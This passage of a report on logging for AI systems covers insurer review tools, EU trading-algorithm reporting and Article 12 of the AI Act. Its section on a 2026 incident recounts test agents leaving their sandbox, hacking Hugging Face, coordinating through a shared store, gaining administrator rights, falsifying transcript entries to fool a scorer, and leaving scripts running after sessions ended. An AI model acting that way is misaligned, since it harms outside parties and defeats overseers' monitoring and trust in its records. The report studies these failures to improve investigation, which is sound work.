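| Decisions that departed from the tool | 4 | 32 |

A regulator who saw only the denial rates would think the two reviewers worked alike. The difference appears when the regulator compares how often each one ends coverage on either side of the predicted date:

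$$G = P(\text{ended} \mid \text{past date}) - P(\text{ended} \mid \text{before date})$$

For A, *G* is 0.90 − 0.025 = 0.875. For B, it is 0.20 − 0.20 = 0, so B's decisions are unrelated to the prediction.

A could have a high *G* without following the tool. If the predictions are accurate, most patients past the date are ready to leave, and a careful physician who never saw a prediction would also score high. B's zero doesn't show that B decides well either, since B may be careless. Suppose the software requires a provisional decision before it reveals the prediction. In 13 of A's 18 denials past the date, A had first chosen to continue coverage and switched after seeing the prediction. B never switched. This would be good evidence that A follows the tool, and that without it A would have ended coverage for 7 patients instead of 20.

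The totals still don't show whether a particular patient lost care because of the tool. Five of A's 18 would have lost coverage anyway, and only the individual case entries show which five. It is just as serious that a pattern can go unnoticed when the letters are read one at a time, since each of A's denials might cite the proper Medicare criteria over a physician's signature. An investigator therefore needs a record of each case, in a format uniform enough to combine with the others.

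The pool also has to include approvals. If 18 of a reviewer's 20 denials came after the predicted date, that means little when nine in ten of all the reviewer's patients had already passed it. The 300 people covered by the March order belong to a proposed class of patients whose benefits the company denied, so their cases alone cannot supply the comparison. Divided evenly among 122 medical directors, they would also come to two or three each, which is enough to find witnesses but far too few to compare reviewers.

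Asking physicians for a provisional decision takes time, and a hurried physician might click anything, so an insurer might ask only in a random sample of cases. A less obvious danger is that a count of departures from the tool, kept to measure how much staff rely on it, can also be used to make them follow it. naviHealth reportedly measured something similar, the distance from the prediction, to discipline staff. Whoever keeps the count should also record who sees it and what they do with it.

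### What an analytic system needs to record

For each score that could affect a person, an investigator would need the following:

- The inputs as they stood when the model ran, with their dates. If a patient develops pneumonia on day 9, a prediction from day 1 describes someone healthier.
- The exact model version, kept in a form that someone can run again with a corrected input.
- The score and its uncertainty. A prediction of 16.6 days with a likely range of 16 to 17 is a reason to review the patient on day 16, while a range of 9 to 30 hardly is.
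- The threshold or target in force that day, including any staff target tied to the score, how managers calculated it, and what followed when someone missed it. For nH Predict this includes the rule for setting review dates.
- The explanation shown, to whom and at what time, along with the other material the reviewer opened. The reasons given to the patient belong here too, because the Lokken plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth broke a promise to list every basis for a denial.
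- The human decision, the name of the person who made it, the time, and the reason in that person's own words. The record should cover approvals as well as denials, the coordinator's choice to refer a case as well as the physician's ruling, and any provisional decision made before the score appeared.

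## Systems that act: the OpenAI agents and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills left their isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to. An officer is supposed to sign off on Draft One's output, and a physician on nH Predict's, before it affects anyone. These agents acted directly, tens of thousands of times over one weekend, and only the records could show what they had done. OpenAI held most of those records but did not realise until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, that its own agents were involved.

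Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what three outside researchers found in the agents' messages and transcripts while working at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

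### From the first message to the match

The agents began writing to one another during training. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in an internal store of software packages: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. They could write to the store because OpenAI had given them a shared credential for it so that they could install software. By late May some agents had also reached the internet without permission, and an internal team had noticed both this and the messages.

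On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a program through a specified flaw. They also saw that the agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. This diagnosis was largely right, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

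A week later the agents' traffic caused an outage of the store. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. The responders took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on 7 July with a rebuilt, empty store, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages through that one too.

The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face shut the agents out on the 13th and disclosed the intrusion on the 16th. It blamed an autonomous system of AI agents but did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), even though it eventually reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as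 a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected.

On 19 July OpenAI's security tool raised another alert, this time about unusual use of the permissions attached to the package store. By then, agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the tests less than six hours later, but nothing in the alert indicated a connection to Hugging Face. They found that connection on 20 July, and OpenAI made it public the following day.

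OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which covers the models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the company expanded this monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for. The June alert did lead responders to the right test run, but they let the run continue.

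### How the two companies joined their evidence

While investigating the 19 July alert, OpenAI's responders found that agents had been storing files in a user's account on an outside service, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". They preserved the files before removing them from public view. The files included credentials for Hugging Face, so OpenAI contacted the company again.

Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials in its response to the intrusion. It had also found the hostname (the network name) of OpenAI's package store and the same account at Organization 1, both of which had come up in OpenAI's investigation too.

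The credentials alone would have left some doubt, because two intruders can steal the same password, or one can publish it for others to use. The agents had started with Hugging Face credentials that they found exposed on the internet. The hostname is stronger evidence because it belonged to a machine that OpenAI ran. The account showed that both companies were looking at the same stockpile of files. Any innocent explanation for all three would be very contrived.

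None of the three was a trace identifier. An agent that breaks into another company's servers has no reason to pass on a trace identifier, and the victim would have no grounds for trusting one. The companies had to rely on values that the agents could hardly avoid leaving behind, and they had to have recorded those values exactly. A log that kept only the name of each tool and the time of each call, as OpenTelemetry's defaults allow, would have contained none of those values.

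Storing working credentials in a log creates a risk because anyone who reads the log can use them. A company can instead store a cryptographic fingerprint of each credential. Two companies that compute fingerprints in the same way can compare them without revealing the credentials.

Chance also played a part. Hugging Face published its disclosure quickly, OpenAI happened to be a customer, and a second alert went off three days later. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, it isn't clear when anyone at OpenAI would have searched the outside account.

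### Why nobody could easily say which agent did what

Many test runs shared a credential for the package store by design, so the credential alone did not show which agent had made a request. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs when it rebuilt the store, but agents could still read parts of the new store anonymously.

The agents posted messages under names they had chosen for themselves. Wijk and colleagues were unsure at first whether each name referred to a single agent, and became confident only when they could match messages to transcripts. On 13 July one agent announced that it had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted reaction. Agents then began signing messages cryptographically, and at least 19 had posted keys by the end of the day. They were making up for a lack of reliable identities that later slowed the investigators.

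OpenAI's staff had a different problem. The people who noticed the signals were not in a position to connect them. An internal team saw messages and forbidden internet access in May, the on-call responders saw the message board in June, and other evidence turned up during the July outage. Yet OpenAI says that when it rebuilt the store, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know that the board existed or how much the communication between agents mattered. Each alert had presumably produced a ticket or a note. If those records had shared identifiers for the test, the model and the store, a search for any one identifier would have found the earlier records.

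The transcripts that OpenAI gave the outside investigators had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the current time. When they tested this method on about 139,000 known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by around nine hours. The agents took less than 13 hours to get from one compromised Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines, so an error that large could make an event appear to happen before its cause.

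### Six days with the transcripts

OpenAI set 26 June to 13 July as the period that the outsiders could examine. They agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The messages in May, the break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the quality of the company's response were out of scope.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site over three visits and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They received a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning. Around 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also available to the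 public.

The original plan was for a single visit, which would have produced much poorer results. OpenAI had at first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, the investigators picked random messages from the board and looked among the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the agent for only three of 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity.

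It then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had interacted with the board. Some were already in the first set. The investigators sampled 100 messages, found the exact action behind 93 of them, and traced another six to a likely agent or its script. The margin of error for this sample is several percentage points, much smaller than the improvement from 30 percent.

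They could run this check only because two separate records covered the same events. From the transcripts alone, they could not have known that most of the relevant agents were missing. The check also changed the findings, since they learned only on the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their transcripts.

The investigators could not have read all this material in six days because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using free credit from OpenAI that they estimate was worth $400,000. The same model had powered some of the agents under investigation. The investigators found errors in its analysis and bias in the agents' favour. In one case, an agent had described a malicious code change as routine, and the model's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. They saw no outright lies in its analysis but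 were not confident that they would have noticed any.

### The falsified transcripts

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, contained falsified entries, which showed commands that had not run or results that the commands had not produced. Every case Wijk and colleagues found was a small and obvious trial. They expect the true share to be somewhat higher, because their automated search missed at least one agent they knew had falsified entries, and they can't rule out subtler falsification. They found no sign that any agent had managed to change entries already written.

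The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the test in the intended way. OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The investigators found little evidence of agents trying to deceive human readers, but a false entry still misleads any investigator who relies on it.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. That is hard to reconcile with the outside investigators' finding of false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. The two statements could both be true if the monitors use a different record, but OpenAI doesn't say in its report that they do. The investigators had not seen that report before publication, so they could not address the discrepancy.

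An execution system has one advantage over a system that writes summaries, because its actions usually leave a second record at the receiving end. If a transcript shows that an agent listed some files, but the file server recorded a deletion, someone can spot the conflict. The agent must not be able to alter the second record. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had again gained administrator rights over the package store. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board in any important way, but they could not exclude it.

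In October, METR published a post arguing that companies should treat the tools that observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, and the falsified 7 percent is a good reason to do so.

### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside investigators' report. It allowed them to quote thirty excerpts of the models' reasoning verbatim. Their private version had more than 100, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed details about how the internal model was trained and about the resets that sometimes wiped part of an agent's recent history. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some judgement calls during drafting and redaction.

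Two experts, Arnold and Llerena, object in a piece carried by Common Dreams that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so at OpenAI's discretion. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in groups such as METR. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong copy of the report, wants investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes. The reader blames OpenAI's terms and not the investigators. Platformer says OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail.

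The outsiders seem to have done honest work on the questions they were allowed to ask. They published findings that reflect badly on OpenAI and reported the gaps in their own data. The criticism is much stronger for the questions that were out of scope. An accident investigator would want to know why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, what information they had at the time, and who approved the restart on 7 July, but the outsiders had no remit to ask. They also depended on OpenAI's goodwill for the data. When they proposed a broader set of records on 3 August, OpenAI first chose to proceed without it, and provided most of what they wanted only after its own check had confirmed the gap. If OpenAI had refused, they could only have reported the refusal publicly.

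Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions for a planned subcommittee investigation, with answers due by 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on 30 September.

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR set out what outside investigators should be able to do. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR's proposal includes running the models involved and analysing their training data, with independent researchers leading or reviewing investigations of the worst incidents. The outside investigators at OpenAI could neither run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, nor analyse the training data, because how the behaviour arose in training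 was out of scope.

Restricting access to a model that has just broken into another company is sensible, but it prevents replay while the restriction lasts. The transcript alone can't show whether a particular agent would have attacked Hugging Face if it had never seen the message board. To find out, an investigator would have to restart the model from the same point, in a much safer environment, with the messages removed. This may still be possible, because OpenAI says it moved the model to restricted storage.

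### A wiki without the models' reasoning

Outsiders had far less evidence about another episode, on a German wiki, which they reconstructed from public posts without the models' reasoning. Such posts can show what agents wrote and the order in which they replied to one another, but they are poor evidence of motive.

The Hugging Face case suggests that an agent's actions can be a poor guide to its motives. An agent that downloads a private archive of test material appears to want the answers, and OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it tagged 97 as interested in the scorer. For about 60 percent, the main motive was understanding or reaching the scorer, while about 30 percent mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators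 did not have time to check this classification carefully, and recorded reasoning may not accurately reflect what drives a model. Still, a company that believed its agents were only stealing answers might protect the answers and leave the scorer exposed.

Posts also omit what an agent considered but did not do. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Between three and six others considered telling a human what was happening, but none did. Anyone reading only the message board would have missed all of this. The posts themselves were often unintelligible without the surrounding transcript, because the agents wrote in dense abbreviations and assumed much shared context.

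### What OpenAI has found in older runs

After the incident, OpenAI began searching the records of earlier training and testing for similar behaviour. By August, according to OpenAI, it had reviewed millions of runs, including the models' reasoning, actions and final outputs. OpenAI found that cheating had increased during the training runs that led to the internal model. In one of those runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

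The August report gives trends and examples, but not how many runs contained unauthorised access or how many outside systems the agents reached in them. A separate review of how the company responds when its models misbehave in training and testing was still under way. METR had documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers in its own list, according to The Decoder. But outsiders can count only incidents that companies disclose or that happen in public.

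Work since then has focused more on future runs than on past ones. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on new models for two weeks and extended its monitoring to more of its systems, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities.

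### What an execution system needs to record

For each action, an investigator would need the time and the following fields.

| Field | What the entry should contain |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | An identifier for this one agent, issued by the system that runs it, with the model version and the run |
| Authority | The instruction or approval that covers the action, who gave it, and its limits |
| Tool | The tool's name and version, and the service it contacts |
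| Arguments | The exact request, with a fingerprint in place of any credential |
| Result | The full response, or a reference to a stored copy |
| Side effect | What changed outside the agent, including anything left running |
| Retries | The attempt number, a link to earlier attempts, and any reset in between |
| Messages | The text, the sender, and which agents read it |

An agent's identity has to come from outside the agent, because an agent can choose any name or use another agent's. It should also be attached to the agent's credential, so that every service the agent contacts automatically records the same identity. OpenAI's published plan covers isolation, monitoring and faster shutdowns at length, but doesn't mention separate credentials for each agent.

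Authority is harder to record than identity. The ExploitGym instructions told each agent to attack one program through one flaw, and some agents noted in their reasoning that this permission did not cover Hugging Face. But agents also took orders from one another. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received tasks that originated with a single coordinating agent. The cryptographic signatures could prove which agent had sent an order, but not that the agent had the authority to give it. A useful log entry would distinguish an operator's instruction from another agent's request, and would record the chain of requests back to a person or as far as it could be traced.

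A tool call's side effects can differ from the result it returns. A tool may report success within a second while the program it started runs for hours. In one case, a script left by an agent posted a message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended. Side effects can also affect other runs. On 19 July, agents from a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. A trace that covered only the later run would show the agents finding the material but not how it got there.

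During the ExploitGym tests, resets sometimes returned an agent to an earlier state and deleted the recent part of its transcript, but the messages it had sent stayed on the board. One agent found messages that it had written but did not remember. After a similar reset, an agent that pays invoices could retry a payment it had already made, and its transcript would show only one payment.

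## A shared record already in use: decision and execution algorithms in European securities trading

Since January 2018, investment firms in the EU have had to report which person or computer algorithm decided on a trade and which one executed it. The duty comes from two 2014 laws, the directive MiFID II and the regulation MiFIR. These laws predate language-model agents, but they gave the industry a standard way to record which system was behind each action, which the Hugging Face investigators lacked. They prescribe the record field by field, whereas the logging duty in the EU's AI Act is more general.

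### Two records of one trade

The investment firm files a *transaction report* with its national regulator by the close of the working day after the trade (European Commission, 2016). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (European Commission, 2017) lists the report's 65 fields.

The exchange or other trading venue that handled the order keeps an *order record*. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017) lists its 51 fields. The record also covers orders that the venue rejected or the firm cancelled, which never produce a transaction report. Venues must keep these records for at least five years, according to *Article 25 Obligation to maintain records*, a page from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator.

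These are the fields that matter most for tracing an algorithm's part in a trade:

| What the field contains | Transaction report | Order record |
|---|---|---|
| Person or algorithm that made the investment decision | Field 57 | Field 4 |
| Person or algorithm responsible for execution | Field 59 | Field 5 |
| Date and time | Field 28 | Field 9 |
| The venue's code for the trade | Field 3 | Field 48 |
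| The venue's code for the order | None | Field 20 |
| What happened to the order | None | Field 21 |

For each trade, the venue creates a code that links the two records. It sends the code to both the buying and selling sides, and each side puts it in its own report. A regulator can start from one trade and find both reports, the orders behind them, and everything that happened to those orders before the trade.

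### How a firm names its algorithms

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a companion set of rules on algorithmic trading, describes an investment decision algorithm as one that determines which financial instrument to buy or sell. An execution algorithm chooses the venue, the firm that receives the order, or other conditions of the trade. The first is roughly an analytic system and the second an execution system. A program that does both jobs would appear in both fields, so the format assigns roles to steps rather than products.

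Each field can identify either a person or an algorithm. Firms enter a national identifier for a person, such as a tax or passport number, and a code of up to 50 characters for an algorithm. A firm that replaces a human trader with a program can therefore keep using the same report format.

The firm chooses the algorithm's identifying code, under three conditions in Article 8. The identifying code must be unique to the set of program code or trading strategy that makes up the algorithm, regardless of what it trades or where. The firm must use it consistently for that algorithm or version. It must also be unique over time, so the firm can't assign a retired algorithm's identifying code to a new one.

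These conditions fit machine learning imperfectly. If a firm retrains a model every week, the model's behaviour may change while the program and the strategy stay the same. Article 8 mentions versions but doesn't define when a change creates a new one. Because each firm makes up its own codes, two firms that license the same faulty program could report it under unrelated codes, and a regulator could not find all of the program's trades from the codes alone.

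Each field also identifies only one person or algorithm. If several shared the execution, the firm names the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance. This prevents the firm from choosing whom or what to blame after the trade, but the report omits the others. Two further fields give the country of the branch that supervises the person who made or executed the decision, and they don't apply to algorithms. When algorithms fill both roles, the report identifies the firm but not anyone inside it who was responsible for them.

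The rules work better when an order passes between firms, where Singh and colleagues expected investigators to lose the trail. If a fund manager passes an order to a broker that agrees to report the trade, the manager must supply the code of the person or algorithm that made the decision, and the broker copies it into its own report. Without such an agreement, each firm reports separately, and the broker treats the manager as the buyer or seller.

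### Clocks, and how they can reverse cause and effect

Linking records from two companies is of limited use if their clocks disagree. New clock rules under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) have applied since 2 March 2026, replacing a 2017 regulation. Firms and venues must synchronise their clocks with Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the international time standard. The permitted divergence from UTC depends on the kind of trading and is set out in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) and, for some venues and services, in the regulation itself.

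| Whose clock | Largest permitted divergence from UTC | Smallest unit recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Firm using high-frequency algorithms | 100 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds |
| Firm trading by voice, through quote requests that need a human answer, or by negotiation | 1 second | 1 second |
| Venue whose system responds within 1 millisecond | 100 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds |
| Venue with a slower electronic system | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond |
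| Venue for voice, human-answered or negotiated trading | 1 second | 1 second |
| Service that publishes or consolidates trade data | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond |

The annex has no row for a firm whose electronic trading is neither high-frequency nor one of the slower kinds, so such a firm's tolerance is unclear.

An invented example shows why fast traders need such tight limits. A large sale on an exchange pushes down a share's price. A firm's algorithm responds by deciding to sell 300 microseconds later, and its order reaches the exchange 300 microseconds after that. The table gives the times in microseconds, first the true times and then those the two companies would record if the exchange's clock were exact and the firm's were wrong by 500 microseconds.

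| Event | Clock | True time | Firm's clock slow | Firm's clock fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price drops | Exchange | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Algorithm decides to sell | Firm | 300 | −200 | 800 |
| Order arrives | Exchange | 600 | 600 | 600 |

The slow clock makes the firm seem to have decided before the price moved, as if someone had tipped it off, while the fast clock makes the decision seem to come after the order it produced.

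If one clock can be wrong by up to $d_1$ and the other by up to $d_2$, an investigator can be sure which of two events came first only when the recorded times $t_1$ and $t_2$ satisfy

$$|t_2 - t_1| > d_1 + d_2$$

When two clocks may each be off by 100 microseconds, the times they record must be more than 200 microseconds apart to establish which event came first. If both clocks were off by the permitted maximum in opposite directions, a true gap of 300 microseconds in the example could shrink to 100 in the records. The events would still appear in the right order, but an investigator with only the records could not be sure of it. If the exchange had a slower system and a tolerance of one millisecond, the same three events could appear in the wrong order without anyone breaking the rules.

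Ordering events is simpler within one venue, because the venue gives each event a sequence number that settles the order of any two with the same timestamp. Similarly, an event in a trace can record the parent event that triggered it, so that link doesn't depend on the clocks. But a firm that reacts to a public price has no parent event to record, so the investigator has to rely on timestamps.

Accuracy also depends on where the system reads the clock. A timestamp taken when an algorithm decides differs from one taken when the message leaves the system. Firms and venues must therefore document exactly where they take timestamps, show that this point stays the same, and review their arrangements at least once a year.

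The European Commission justifies the looser limits on clock accuracy by cost and by the delay people already introduce when they agree a trade by hand. The same reasoning would suit other AI systems. A tool that drafts police reports has little need for microsecond accuracy, but clocks accurate to a second would have helped the outsiders who studied OpenAI's agents.

### One order from decision to execution

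Suppose a fund manager has permission to invest on a client's behalf. The manager's decision algorithm, ALPHA7, decides to buy 10,000 shares in a company. Its execution algorithm, ROUTE3, sends the order to an exchange with a maximum price of €20.00. Part of the order trades at once, and the rest trades only after ROUTE3 raises the maximum price by two cents.

The exchange's order record would contain four events, all with the same order code and with ALPHA7 and ROUTE3 in the fields for decision and execution:

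| Time | Event code | Meaning | Maximum price | Shares left | Trade code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.1204 | NEWO | New order | €20.00 | 10,000 | |
| 10:00:00.3501 | PARF | Partly filled | €20.00 | 6,000 | T1 |
| 10:00:02.0410 | REME | Changed by the member | €20.02 | 6,000 | |
| 10:00:02.0413 | FILL | Filled | €20.02 | 0 | T2 |

The third event code also identifies the source of the change. The format has separate codes for a change by the exchange's member (here the manager), an automatic change by the exchange's software, and a change by the exchange's staff. If the exchange's software had moved the price, the code would have been REMA, and nobody would blame ROUTE3 for the change.

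The manager then files two transaction reports, one for 4,000 shares with the trade code T1 and one for 6,000 shares with T2. Each lists the client, the share, the price and both algorithms. Neither includes the price change, since that was not a trade, but the regulator can use T2 to find the order and, through it, the change.

### What a supervisor can and cannot learn

Now suppose the regulator suspects *spoofing*, in which a trader places orders they don't intend to have filled, to mislead others. It searches for every order with ROUTE3 in the execution field and finds that on 40 occasions that month, ROUTE3 placed a very large sell order, bought a small number of shares as the price dipped, and cancelled the sell order within a second. One such cancellation means little, but 40 are enough for the regulator to ask for an explanation. Like the reviewers of nursing-home stays, the regulator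 could see the pattern only by comparing many cases recorded in a uniform format. The transaction reports would have shown 40 ordinary purchases, because the cancelled orders exist only in the order record.

The regulator can also reconstruct what happened on the exchange around those orders. Venues record each order's type and its priority in the queue, partly so that regulators can replicate how the order behaved.

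The record has no equivalent for the decision. It contains the code ALPHA7 but not the prices, forecasts or news that ALPHA7 used, or its settings. If the manager had a language model summarise company announcements for ALPHA7, and the model reported a loss as a profit, the resulting purchase would look exactly like a sound one in the record. The format has no field for an interpretive step. It also omits decisions not to trade and orders that the firm's own controls stopped before they reached a venue.

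To go further, the regulator has to ask the manager for internal records, which it can identify precisely by the algorithm's code, the order code and the time. The European Commission's companion rules on algorithmic trading help because their annex includes a table of information on "every initial decision to deal". The shared record is mainly a good index to more detailed material, but whether that material would explain ALPHA7's decision depends on what the firm kept.

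### Who checks the reports

Entries in a mandatory format can still be wrong. Article 15 of the transaction-reporting rules requires firms to test their reporting process and regularly compare the trading desk's records with data samples from the regulator. If the regulator supplies none, firms compare the desk's records with the reports they filed. They must also check for missing, duplicate and incorrect reports, and promptly tell the regulator about any errors.

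These checks work much better for some fields than for others. The buyer, the seller and the venue each record a trade's price and quantity, so a mistake in one record conflicts with the other two. The code identifying the algorithm comes only from the firm that runs it. If a trading desk labels ALPHA7's decisions as ALPHA6's, the wrong code can reach both the venue and the regulator, and every later comparison will find a match. The European Commission sets out these checks without giving an error rate, so they show which errors the rules were meant to catch, but not how often those errors occur.

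### What uniform reporting costs

Financial firms complain about the cost, and the EU's own regulator, ESMA, largely agrees with them. Its *Transaction reporting* (2026) estimates current operating costs at between €1.0 billion and €4.2 billion a year for three sets of rules together: MiFIR, EMIR (which covers derivatives) and SFTR (which covers securities lending and similar deals). Only a few of the fields in one of the three are for naming algorithms, so the figure should not be read as the cost of naming them.

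ESMA blames much of the cost on overlapping duties, rules that change at different times, and *dual-sided reporting*, in which both parties report the same deal and must then reconcile their versions. FESE (2025), which represents European exchanges, also named overlapping and misaligned responsibilities as a core problem. These complaints are mostly about having several formats, so they support a common record more than they count against it.

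ESMA began looking for a remedy on 23 June 2025. According to RegAlert, which summarises regulatory documents, ESMA concluded that the burden required a comprehensive review, not separate amendments to the transaction and order rules. It published an interim report in May 2026 and a final report on 2 July. In the final report, ESMA recommends that firms report each transaction once, in a single framework whose modules vary by product type, and that authorities share the data.

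ESMA (2026) estimates net savings of €250 million to €1.0 billion a year, with the cost of the change recovered in three to four years. On its estimates, recurring costs would fall by about 22 to 24 percent, to between €750 million and €3.2 billion a year, so even a well-designed uniform record is expensive at this scale.

The modular design extends the approach of the transaction report. Many of the report's fields apply only to certain products, such as the maturity date of a bond or the strike price of an option, while the firm, the time and the trade's reference number are common to all. A record for AI systems could likewise combine common fields with others that vary by role.

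Some savings would reduce the evidence available. If only one party reported a deal, the regulator could no longer compare the two parties' reports, and the remaining report could include the other party's algorithm codes only if that party supplied them.

None of the long-term plan is law. CMS's *ESMA* (2026), a law firm's notice on the final report, says that any next step depends on negotiations over changes to MiFIR, EMIR and SFTR. ESMA leaves developing the reporting templates, in dialogue with industry experts, to the later implementation stage, so it is probably still undecided whether the separate entries for deciding and executing algorithms will be kept.

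## A legal duty to log: Article 12 of the EU AI Act and its standards

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 to regulate AI across most of the economy. Article 12 requires certain AI systems to be able to keep a log, but nobody has to comply before December 2027. The article lists what the log must contain for only one kind of system, whereas the EU's trading rules prescribe reports down to the length of the code that identifies an algorithm. For the other systems, each company has to work out what to log from its own assessment of the risks, with help from two technical standards that Europe had not yet adopted in late 2026.

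### What the Act requires, and of whom

Article 12 applies only to *high-risk* systems. An AI system is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, as hiring and credit scoring are. It is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs an outside assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain both routes, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Annex III lists uses in eight areas, and the Commission treats these as exhaustive. The list includes neither securities trading nor payment fraud detection, so the bank that froze its customer's account in the opening example would probably have no duty under Article 12.

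The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses it. The provider has to build the log. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. It must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

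- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has modified it substantially since its original assessment
- helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

Only remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people by their faces or other features, usually at a distance, have a fixed minimum. Their logs must contain:

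- the date and time at which each use began and ended
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identities of the people who verified the result

If police stopped the wrong person, an investigator could use this record to find the image that led to the match and the people who confirmed it. But the list doesn't include the match score or the cut-off for reporting a match, so the investigator might not be able to tell a near-certain match from a marginal one.

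Providers must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. The duty covers only logs under the provider's control, and other laws, particularly data protection law, can set a different period (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). *Article 26* gives deployers the same duty with the same limits.

Article 12 requires that a system be able to keep a log, not that it actually keep one. Axon's draft retention, which is off by default, shows that this difference can matter. The retention duties cover logs that the system has already generated, and none of these provisions expressly forbids a deployer from switching logging off. The gap is probably small, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, an official summary, and a provider can include logging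 in those instructions.

### The new dates and the exemption for older systems

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because of delays in preparing the standards. It did not change the text of Articles 12, 19 or 26.

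Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model. A vendor that lawfully sold its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling identical copies for years without adding a log. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

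Tools built on language models may lose the exemption sooner, because vendors often replace the underlying model. Whether a new model counts as a significant change to the design is likely to be disputed.

### Two standards, one built on the other

A company can follow a technical standard instead of interpreting Article 12 by itself. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews a finished European standard against the Act. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and companies that follow it are then presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

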